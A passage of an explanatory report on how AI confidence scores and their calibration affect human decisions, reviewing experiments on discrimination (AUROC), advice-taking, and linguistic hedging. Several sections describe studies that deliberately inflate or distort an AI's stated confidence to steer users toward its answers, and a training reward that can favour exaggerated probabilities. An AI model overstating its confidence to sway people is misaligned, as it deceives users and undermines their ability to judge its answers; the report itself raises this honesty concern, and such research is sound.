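| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
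| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Among the four equally accurate assistants, people's final accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.78 as the scores became more informative. The overall trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the step from 0.67 to 0.69 could be, because each group had only 21 to 23 people and individual results varied by more than 0.02. That step matters most for current language models, since most AUROCs in Yona and colleagues' review were no higher than 0.85.

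No group saw the assistant's answers without confidence scores, so the experiment compares informative scores with useless ones and doesn't measure how much people gain from seeing scores rather than none. The useless scores seem to have done little harm, since the group that saw them did about as well as it would have by accepting every answer.

The confidence scale also differed from the one used in this report. It ran from 0 for "purely guessing" to 100 for "totally certain", but someone guessing among four colours is right a quarter of the time, so a 60 from the assistant didn't mean a 60 per cent chance of being right. People had to learn from the feedback how likely the assistant was to be right at each score.

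### What perfect use would achieve

Li and Steyvers's formula starts with a person who is right with probability h on every trial and knows it. The AI is right with probability a. Its scores, converted to log-odds, follow one bell curve when it is right and another of the same width when it is wrong. The centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, and d determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

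Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of 1.0, an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.73, and an AUROC of 0.99 to 3.29.

A perfect user knows how often the AI is right at each score, and follows it whenever its answer is more likely to be right than their own. That produces a cut-off, which is the score at which the AI's chance of being right equals h. A share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones score below the cut-off, where

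r = (logit(h) − logit(a)) ÷ d − d/2

The person keeps their own answer on those trials and takes the AI's on the rest, so

final accuracy = a × (1 − Φ(r)) + h × (a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d))

The left-hand term is the number of correct answers the person takes from the AI. The other term is the number of trials on which they keep their own answer, multiplied by their chance of being right.

With h = 0.55, a = 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.89, the cut-off excludes 13 per cent of the AI's right answers and 73 per cent of its wrong ones. In 100 trials, the person follows the AI on about 67 and gets 58 of them right. On the other 33, they rely on themselves and get 18 right, for a total of 76. If the AUROC rises to 0.99, the person follows the AI on about 66 trials, but only two of those answers are wrong, down from nine. More informative scores change which answers a perfect user takes from the AI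 without making the user rely on it more often.

At an AUROC of 0.50, d is zero and no cut-off helps. The best policy is then to always follow whoever is more accurate. Here that is the AI, and following it gives an accuracy of 0.66.

By this standard, people who used the scores perfectly would have done 16 points better with the most informative of the four equally accurate assistants than with the least informative, but the actual difference was 11 points. Whenever the scores carried information, people fell two to four points short of perfect use. Two of the groups started at 0.53 instead of 0.55, but that lowers the predictions by less than a point.

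With the less accurate assistant, people slightly beat the prediction. That group started at 0.57, and for someone starting there the formula gives 0.78, which is exactly what they achieved. This version of Li and Steyvers's framework isn't a strict upper bound, although they describe the framework as one. Someone who can tell which of their own answers were guesses has information that the formula leaves out (a longer version lets the person's confidence vary). Also, if a person and the assistant chose the same colour and the assistant turns out to be very unsure, the person can switch to another colour, but the formula only allows a choice between the person's answer and the assistant's.

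### A less accurate assistant can help more

People ended up at 0.78 with the assistant that was right 55 per cent of the time, and at 0.73 with the more accurate assistant whose AUROC was 0.89. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. After adjusting for how well people had started, they found that people did significantly better with the less accurate assistant than with each of the three that had lower AUROCs.

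If the scores are perfect, the person accepts all of the AI's right answers and relies on themselves for the rest. Their final accuracy is a + (1 − a) × h, where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. For the less accurate assistant, this is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.80. An assistant that is right 66 per cent of the time but gives no hint of which answers are wrong can't raise the same person's accuracy above 0.66.

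The advantage depends on how often the person would be right without the AI. Someone who is almost never right alone should accept every AI answer, however low its score, and so does better with whichever AI is more accurate. Li and Steyvers show this with a person who is right 1 per cent of the time.

Developers may not face such a choice often, because the more accurate model is usually the more informative one too. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC across 102 versions of open language models on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test. Exceptions included three versions of Llama with low accuracy and high AUROCs. A companion paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, reports that better discrimination by either the AI or the person also improved joint results on a real image-classification dataset.

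Li and Steyvers also compared the accuracy of people working with an assistant to that of the better of the two alone. Across the four equally accurate assistants, the pair's margin grew by about 10 points as AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.99. An assistant with uninformative scores can raise a weaker person to its own accuracy, but for the pair to do better than that, the person needs some way of knowing when to overrule the assistant.

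### Labels that point the wrong way

AUROC can fall below 0.50, as it does for scorer D, when wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people see confidence like this. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had got about 26 per cent right.

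Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence was what Fregosi and colleagues call well calibrated, and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated. They don't use "calibrated" in its usual sense, so this is weaker evidence for calibration than it looks. They call the confidence on a single answer calibrated if a right answer has a high label or a wrong answer has a low one. Of the 20 puzzles, eight had labels that matched in this way, seven had reversed labels, and five had medium ones.

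Calibration in the usual sense is a property of a group of answers, so one confident mistake doesn't make the scores miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues instead varied discrimination. Every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one with the matched labels (an AUROC of 1), and lower confidence with the reversed labels (an AUROC of 0). The comparison between 20 points and 2 points is therefore between a perfect version of scorer B and an extreme version of scorer D. Fregosi and colleagues come close to this reading when they equate miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive sensitivity.

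Someone who trusted the reversed labels would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one. People still gained slightly, probably because most of them started with a wrong answer and had little to lose. Those who started with the right answer usually kept it, even when the AI contradicted them with high confidence. Low labels on right answers did more damage than high labels on wrong ones. People who started with a wrong answer mostly accepted the AI's right answer when its label was high, but mostly rejected it when its label was low.

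The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the puzzles with reversed labels may have been harder, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't report how much of the advice in each set was right, and people can gain more from a set with more right advice.

Reversing the confidence labels hardly affected how useful people found the advice. On a four-point scale, they gave advice an average usefulness rating of 2.21 when the labels were matched and 2.09 when they were reversed. The difference between high and low labels was about five times as large, at 2.48 against 1.87, so people rated the advice mainly by how confident it sounded.

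### Advisers that differ in one respect

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, separated discrimination from average confidence, which the puzzle study did not do. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and estimated the probability that they were right. They then saw the judgment and confidence of a simulated adviser, gave a final answer and learned the true direction.

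Each participant received advice from seven advisers, for 54 trials each. One adviser matched the participant's own accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity, which is the correlation between confidence and being right. Each of the other six differed from the participant in only one of these. One was 20 points more accurate and another 20 points less accurate. Two were 20 points more or less confident on average. The last two had correlations of about 0.7 and zero, compared with an average of a little over 0.2 among participants.

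Zonca and colleagues also built a statistical model that calculated the best possible final answer on every trial, using only what the person had seen up to then. They used it to measure how much of the adviser's information people failed to use.

In the first of two experiments, the adviser with informative confidence scores raised people's accuracy by 11 points, although it was no more accurate than they were. Using its advice perfectly would have added another 8 points. In the second experiment, people gained 15 points and fell 6 points short of perfect use. With the uninformative adviser, people did about as well as perfect use would have allowed, because its advice could add little.

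Much of the loss came from people trusting themselves too much. When a person and an adviser are equally accurate, the person's final answer should on average fall halfway between their two judgments, but people moved only about 36 per cent of the way toward the adviser's. They made nearly full use of changes in their own confidence, but much less use of changes in the adviser's.

They also gave too much weight to advisers with high average confidence. They saw the true answer after every trial, but only partly corrected for an adviser's tendency to overstate its confidence. This is direct evidence that calibration matters to users, because even people who could in principle learn from feedback to discount scorer C's inflated numbers may not discount them fully.

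After each block in the first experiment, Zonca and colleagues asked people to describe the adviser. People could tell which advisers were more or less accurate than themselves, but they couldn't reliably tell informative confidence from uninformative confidence. They rated the informative adviser as about 7 points more accurate than themselves, although the two were equally accurate. They seem to have noticed that this adviser was useful, but attributed that to its accuracy rather than its informative confidence.

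People differed widely in how much they gained from advice. The third of participants whose decisions were closest to the model's gained 13 points on average, while the third whose decisions were furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers. Some of that gap comes from how Zonca and colleagues formed the groups, since people who use advice well usually gain more from it. But people who were poor at judging their own accuracy also made worse use of the adviser's confidence, even after accounting for how good they were at the task. Scores may therefore be least useful to people who especially need help judging answers.

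### Should a system say how informative its scores are?

If people can't sense how informative an adviser's confidence is, perhaps the system should show them. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, propose that an AI accompany each answer with its confidence in that answer, its long-run accuracy on the task, and a measure of how well its confidence has separated right answers from wrong ones.

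Lee and colleagues base their argument on experiments by Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in which two people looked for a faint pattern and had to agree on an answer. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than either person alone, and the best explanation was that they weighed each other's judgments by stated confidence. When one person was much worse than the other, combining their judgments hurt accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that users need to know how accurate the AI is before combining its judgment with their own. Users also need to know whether the AI's confidence tracks correctness, because if it doesn't, weighing answers by confidence won't help.

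They suggest that users might find *metacognitive efficiency* easier to read. This compares a system's sensitivity with the level one would expect from its accuracy on the task, so 1 is the ideal value. (Accurate systems tend to have higher sensitivity, which makes the unadjusted figure hard to judge.)

Zonca and colleagues' second experiment came close to testing this proposal. Before each block, a new group of 43 people saw their own and the adviser's accuracy and average confidence, along with graphs of how confident each was when right and when wrong. People could now tell the advisers apart on all three traits. But overall, the weight they gave to advice was no closer to the ideal than in the first experiment. They did respond somewhat better when the adviser was more confident than they were.

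That result weakens the case for disclosure but doesn't settle it. Both groups got feedback after every trial, so the extra information was less useful to them than it would be to a chatbot user who never learns the right answer. Zonca and colleagues also taught people how to read the graphs but not how to use them when weighing advice. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that people may not use even good confidence reports well.

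Users can already learn much of this from calibrated scores, because when these scores discriminate poorly, they stay close to the base rate, as scorer A's do. A separate report on sensitivity is most useful when the scores are badly calibrated or, as in Li and Steyvers's experiment, aren't probabilities at all.

A simpler benefit of stating the system's overall accuracy may be that it keeps people from overestimating the system's confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* describes this overestimate as an "illusion of confidence" in AI systems. People's impression of a system's confidence is affected by how accurate they already believe it to be and by how quickly it decides. One of the paper's experiments suggests that telling people the overall accuracy can prevent the illusion.

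### What readers infer from the text

Most chatbot users see no score, so they judge each answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information is lost this way. They recorded each model's internal probability for its answer. They then showed people the question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

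| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only a little better than guessing, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models are old, and newer ones may word low-confidence answers differently. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the test had more doubtful answers than a typical conversation would.

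Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model wrote only a short phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

In a second round of experiments, people read explanations that opened with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. To estimate what would happen if this wording always matched the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the responses to explanations whose wording happened to match. On those responses, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

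Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, which is the clearest null result among these studies. Few participants had studied the subjects covered, so knowing that the model's answer was doubtful was little use to them when they had no better one. They agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model's answers to those questions were right in 39 per cent.

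Li and Steyvers's formula suggests that the participants could have gained little. Untrained online workers get about 35 per cent of such questions right. If someone at that level worked with a model that was right 52 per cent of the time and made perfect use of scores with an AUROC of 0.75, they would get about 55 per cent right. A three-point gain over the model alone would be easy to miss in an experiment of this size, and people who see only a verbal hint have less information than those scores provide.

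Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people were more inclined to trust predictions with confidence scores above 80 per cent and more sceptical of those below 60. This is a desirable response, but Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which confidence ratings affected people's trust without leading to better decisions. A study that measures only whether people trust high scores more than low ones therefore can't show that the scores improved their decisions.

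### From simulated advisers to ordinary use

The scores were easier to use in these experiments than they would be in a chat window. In both dot tasks, people saw the right answer after every trial. Zonca and colleagues found that people's use of advice settled after about 18 trials with an adviser. A chatbot user may ask 18 questions on different subjects and never find out which answers were wrong, and so has to take the scores more or less at face value. Calibration therefore probably matters more outside the laboratory than these experiments suggest.

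The participants also had to reconsider every answer. F-Secure's survey found that many chatbot users rarely check answers, and a confidence score beside the answer may not change that habit. But people who use one system every day for a single kind of work could learn what its scores mean much better than anyone can in half an hour.

Simulated advisers' mistakes may also be easier for people to correct than real models' mistakes. Li and Steyvers's formula assumes that a person is just as likely to be right when the AI's confidence is low as when it is high. That assumption suited their dot task because every animation had the same mix of dots. With a real model, a low score often means that the question is hard, and questions that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. In the worked example with an AUROC of 0.89, the person relied on their own judgment for 33 trials and got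 55 per cent of them right. If they got only 40 per cent right because those trials were harder, their final accuracy would fall from 0.76 to 0.71, which would halve the gain from the scores.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, ordinary users can look things up. There was nothing to look up in the dot tasks, and Steyvers and colleagues told people not to search for the trivia answers, so people who saw a low score had only their own opinion to rely on. A lawyer who sees a low score beside a citation can open the case, and a difficult question doesn't necessarily make the case harder to find. When checks are this reliable, the score helps by directing users to the answers that need checking, as in the accept-or-check calculation. That benefit would appear as more errors caught per hour of checking, which none of these experiments measured.

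## Is the best-calibrated score always the best one to show?

Calibrated scores suit a user who takes them at face value. In a few experiments, though, people did better with less calibrated scores, either because they discounted the advice or because the calibrated scores fit poorly with what they already believed.

### Exaggerating for people who discount advice

Zonca and colleagues found that people moved only about a third of the way towards the judgment of an equally accurate adviser. An AI could compensate for this by overstating its confidence. Suppose a user gives answer X a 0.60 chance of being right, and an AI working from separate evidence gives the only alternative, Y, a 0.75 chance. Combined properly, the two estimates give Y a 0.67 chance. A user who gives the AI's log-odds a third of their proper weight would stay with X, but would switch to Y if the AI showed 0.90.

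*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea. People answered two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes by moving a pointer along a scale. They then saw "AI" advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

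People changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict these changes and used it to find the distortion of the scores that should help people most. The distortion gave even the least certain advice a substantial minimum confidence, but never changed which answer the advice favoured. New participants who saw the distorted scores were more accurate on nearly all tasks. In a further test in the UK, the gain over undistorted scores was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

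The distorted scores contained no new information. They helped because people followed advice that was better than their own judgment. On paintings, the advice was right 90 per cent of the time, while people working alone were right 64 per cent of the time. The benefit was smaller on sarcasm and incomes, where the advice was right 78 per cent of the time and people working alone were right a little over 70 per cent of the time.

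Exaggeration can also make people follow too much bad advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Everyone got advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, but its mean confidence differed between groups:

| AI's mean confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) |
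|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

The group with average match gained the most. Only 26 per cent of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

Showing a distorted score also raises a question of honesty. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and isn't ready for practical use. Telling users about the distortion may not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. Most people now recognised the overconfidence and followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their overall results were no better.

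Users also differ in how much they discount the AI's score. Someone who doesn't discount it and gives X a 0.80 chance should stay with X after seeing a calibrated 0.75 for Y. An inflated 0.90 would make this user switch to Y, the less likely answer.

The same user may also discount scores differently after some practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from the confidence score alone whether an AI was right, and after each trial they learned whether it was. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten of 50. With ordinary scores, it rose from 62 to 86 per cent. So people who get feedback can learn to correct for exaggeration, and any benefit from exaggeration may wear off. However, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so the pattern was much easier to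 learn than a real model's would be.

### When the score clashes with the user's own judgment

Calibration averages over all the answers with the same score, regardless of what the user thought of them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can leave a sensible user unable to make the best decisions. Their sensible user, after accepting one answer, would also accept any other for which the user's own confidence and the AI's score are both at least as high.

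Their proof starts from an example with six equally common combinations of the user's confidence and the AI's score. The table adds numbers to this example for a user choosing between accepting an answer and checking it. Each entry is the share of answers that are right.

| User's own confidence | AI's score 0.50 | AI's score 0.60 | AI's score 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | no cases | no cases |
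| Medium | 0.30 | 0.90 | no cases |
| High | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The AI's scores are perfectly calibrated. Answers scored 0.60 are right 60 per cent of the time overall, but 90 per cent of the time in one group and 30 per cent in the other. The user's confidence is also a fair guide, since the answers are right 30 per cent of the time when it is low, 60 per cent when it is medium and 70 per cent when it is high.

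If an error carries a loss of 1 and a check a loss of 0.3, the user should accept the three groups that are 90 per cent right and check the rest, for an average loss of 0.20 per answer. But at a score of 0.60, this means accepting the answers they are only moderately confident about and checking the ones they feel sure of, which no sensible rule would do. The best sensible rule has an average loss of 0.267 per answer, and the user could do equally well by ignoring their own judgment and accepting only the answers scored 0.90.

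Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even when the score is the true chance given everything the AI can observe, because the user may have other information. They call scores *aligned* with the user if the chance of being right never falls when the AI's confidence and the user's both rise. One way to align scores is multicalibration, with the user's own confidence levels as the groups. In the table, this would replace the AI's scores with 0.30 and 0.90, and a sensible user could then make the best choice every time.

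That repair also raises the resolution of the scores from 0.02 to 0.09, because the new scores take account of the user's confidence. So the example gives little reason to prefer worse calibration. The original scores were calibrated but didn't reflect large differences in accuracy, and the user had no sensible way to make up for the missing information. The repair is difficult in practice because the system has to ask users how confident they are before it shows a score, and it needs marked answers for each confidence level.

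Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed about 15,000 judgments on the same four kinds of question that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The city photographs, where the scores were almost perfectly aligned, were the only task on which people with AI advice had a higher AUROC than the AI alone. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so alignment may not explain the result.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this more directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game with 703 players. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate, which was calibrated by design, and could change their guess. To create poor alignment, the experimenters showed one group too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's estimate, and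 too many when it was less red.

Players who began with the worse guess ended with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group. Yet the AI's measured expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest in the poorly aligned group, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the others, so a lower calibration error didn't mean more help.

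Better scores alone would probably produce less than the 15-point difference, because the experimenters changed alignment by changing the cards that people saw. A fourth group saw the same kind of misleading cards as the poorly aligned group, but with scores multicalibrated to players' confidence, and chose the better colour only about 2 points more often than the poorly aligned group. The best sensible rule was almost as accurate in the poorly aligned group as in the others, so the obstacle in the 2023 proof can't explain much of the difference.

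Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn to use the scores. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much an ideal learner loses while finding the best rule, with and without alignment. Without it, the learner may have to work out what to do separately for every combination of the user's confidence and the AI's. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of the user's. If the user has four levels of confidence and the AI gives whole percentages from 0 to 100, the learner needs four cut-offs instead of 404 separate choices.

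### A cautious display that teaches

A display can also affect people's judgments after the AI is removed. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment from November 2026 in which 300 novices estimated the chance that a white blood cell was cancerous. They first judged 100 images and learned the correct answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction after giving their own estimate. The final test had no AI and no feedback.

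Everyone used the same AI, which classified about 94 per cent of the images correctly. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious because the AI had learned from people's averaged estimates. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, and the last saw only "blast" (the cancerous type) or "non-blast". Recalibration lowered the reliability term of the AI's scores from 0.036 to 0.005.

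Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated display became better calibrated. The reliability term of its members' own estimates fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while it hardly changed in the other two groups.

The novices were initially right about 70 per cent of the time, but almost half of their estimates were 0.10 or below or 0.90 or above. The recalibrated AI gave such extreme scores to more than 80 per cent of the images. That was justified for a model that was right 94 per cent of the time, but it was a poor example for novices to follow. The cautious display showed confidence levels closer to what the novices' own skill warranted.

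People seem to have learned to be more cautious in general, without learning which cells were more doubtful. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group with the cautious display, but not clearly more than in either of the other groups. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three. Comparing the estimates by Blackwell's ordering also gave no sign that people had learned from the cautious display to tell difficult cells from easy ones.

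People took the final test without the AI, so it measured what they had learned. It doesn't show that a doctor would make better decisions while looking at the cautious scores. Someone relying on the AI for a diagnosis would normally want the recalibrated scores, which rank the cells in the same order and are much closer to the true frequencies. The study also covered only one task in a single session, so the improvement may not last or carry over to other judgments.

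Vodrahalli and colleagues helped people by making scores more extreme, and this experiment did so by making them less extreme, so a distortion chosen for one purpose could easily do harm if used for the other. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version used for teaching.

### Numbers, words and evidence

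A system can also lose information when it turns a score into something easier to read. For example, labelling every score of 0.75 or more "high" would merge scorer C's two scores, as wide bins do.

When labels replace calibrated scores, the resolution lost is the average variance of the scores that share a label. If the scores are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, rounding them to the nearest 10 per cent loses only about 3 per cent of their resolution. Three labels of equal width lose 11 per cent, and two lose 25 per cent. Coarse labels therefore needn't be very harmful if the cut-offs fall where the scores vary. Many language models give confidences that are nearly all above 80 per cent, and a single label for that range would hide most of the differences between those confidences.

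Readers may also disagree about what a word like "likely" means. Numbers are more precise, but people don't necessarily take them literally. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) use a standard formula from behavioural economics for how people perceive probabilities. With their settings, a stated 90 per cent feels like about 79 per cent, and a stated 10 per cent feels like about 17. They therefore distorted calibrated scores in the opposite direction, showing a 79 per cent chance as roughly 90.

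People saw these scores and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Their answers followed the model's predictions more closely with the distorted scores than with the calibrated ones, although people didn't report trusting the model more. This suggests the distortion made people respond more strongly to the scores, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

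Showing evidence may sometimes be better than showing a score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by an AI. People relied too much on assistance that included the AI's verdict and confidence, but not on assistance that showed only search results and selected evidence. Confidence was still useful for combining human and AI ratings, which was more accurate than using either alone.

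### What should a hedge track?

A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" could describe how likely an answer is to be right or how consistently the model gives it. Yona and colleagues argue that it should describe consistency. Under what they call *faithful uncertainty*, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one.

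They mainly argue that this is achievable. A hedge about consistency only has to match the model's own behaviour, whereas a hedge about correctness has to match facts that the model may have learned wrongly. A developer can check consistency by asking the same question repeatedly. Yona and colleagues also point out that hedging keeps answers that a stricter system would withhold, so each user can decide which to check.

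But a user deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. If a model repeats a common misconception every time, a faithful hedge will express full confidence in it. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect them to become rarer as models' knowledge improves. Until then, a faithful hedge helps users find errors only to the extent that inconsistent answers tend to be wrong. Del and colleagues' results suggest that a hedge based on agreement would be informative but would leave many errors unflagged.

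Training a model to hedge faithfully is also difficult. Training examples are fixed, but the model's uncertainty changes during training. An example that teaches it to express doubt about a fact becomes misleading once it has learned that fact. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, instead of using its own uncertainty.

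*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band and colleagues, 2024) defines linguistic calibration by the effect of a model's wording on readers. During training, the model writes a passage that may include phrases such as "I estimate a 70 per cent chance". A second model, standing in for the reader, uses the passage to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The first model receives a higher reward when those probabilities score better against the true answer under a proper measure.

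Like the Brier reward, this encourages selective hedging, because readers can't tell stronger claims from weaker ones if every passage has the same vague hedge.

The method works only as well as the simulated reader matches real ones. It can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 79 per cent chance of being true, and readers treat a stated 90 per cent as 79. Writing "90 per cent" then gives those readers the right forecast, but anyone who takes the number literally will be overconfident.
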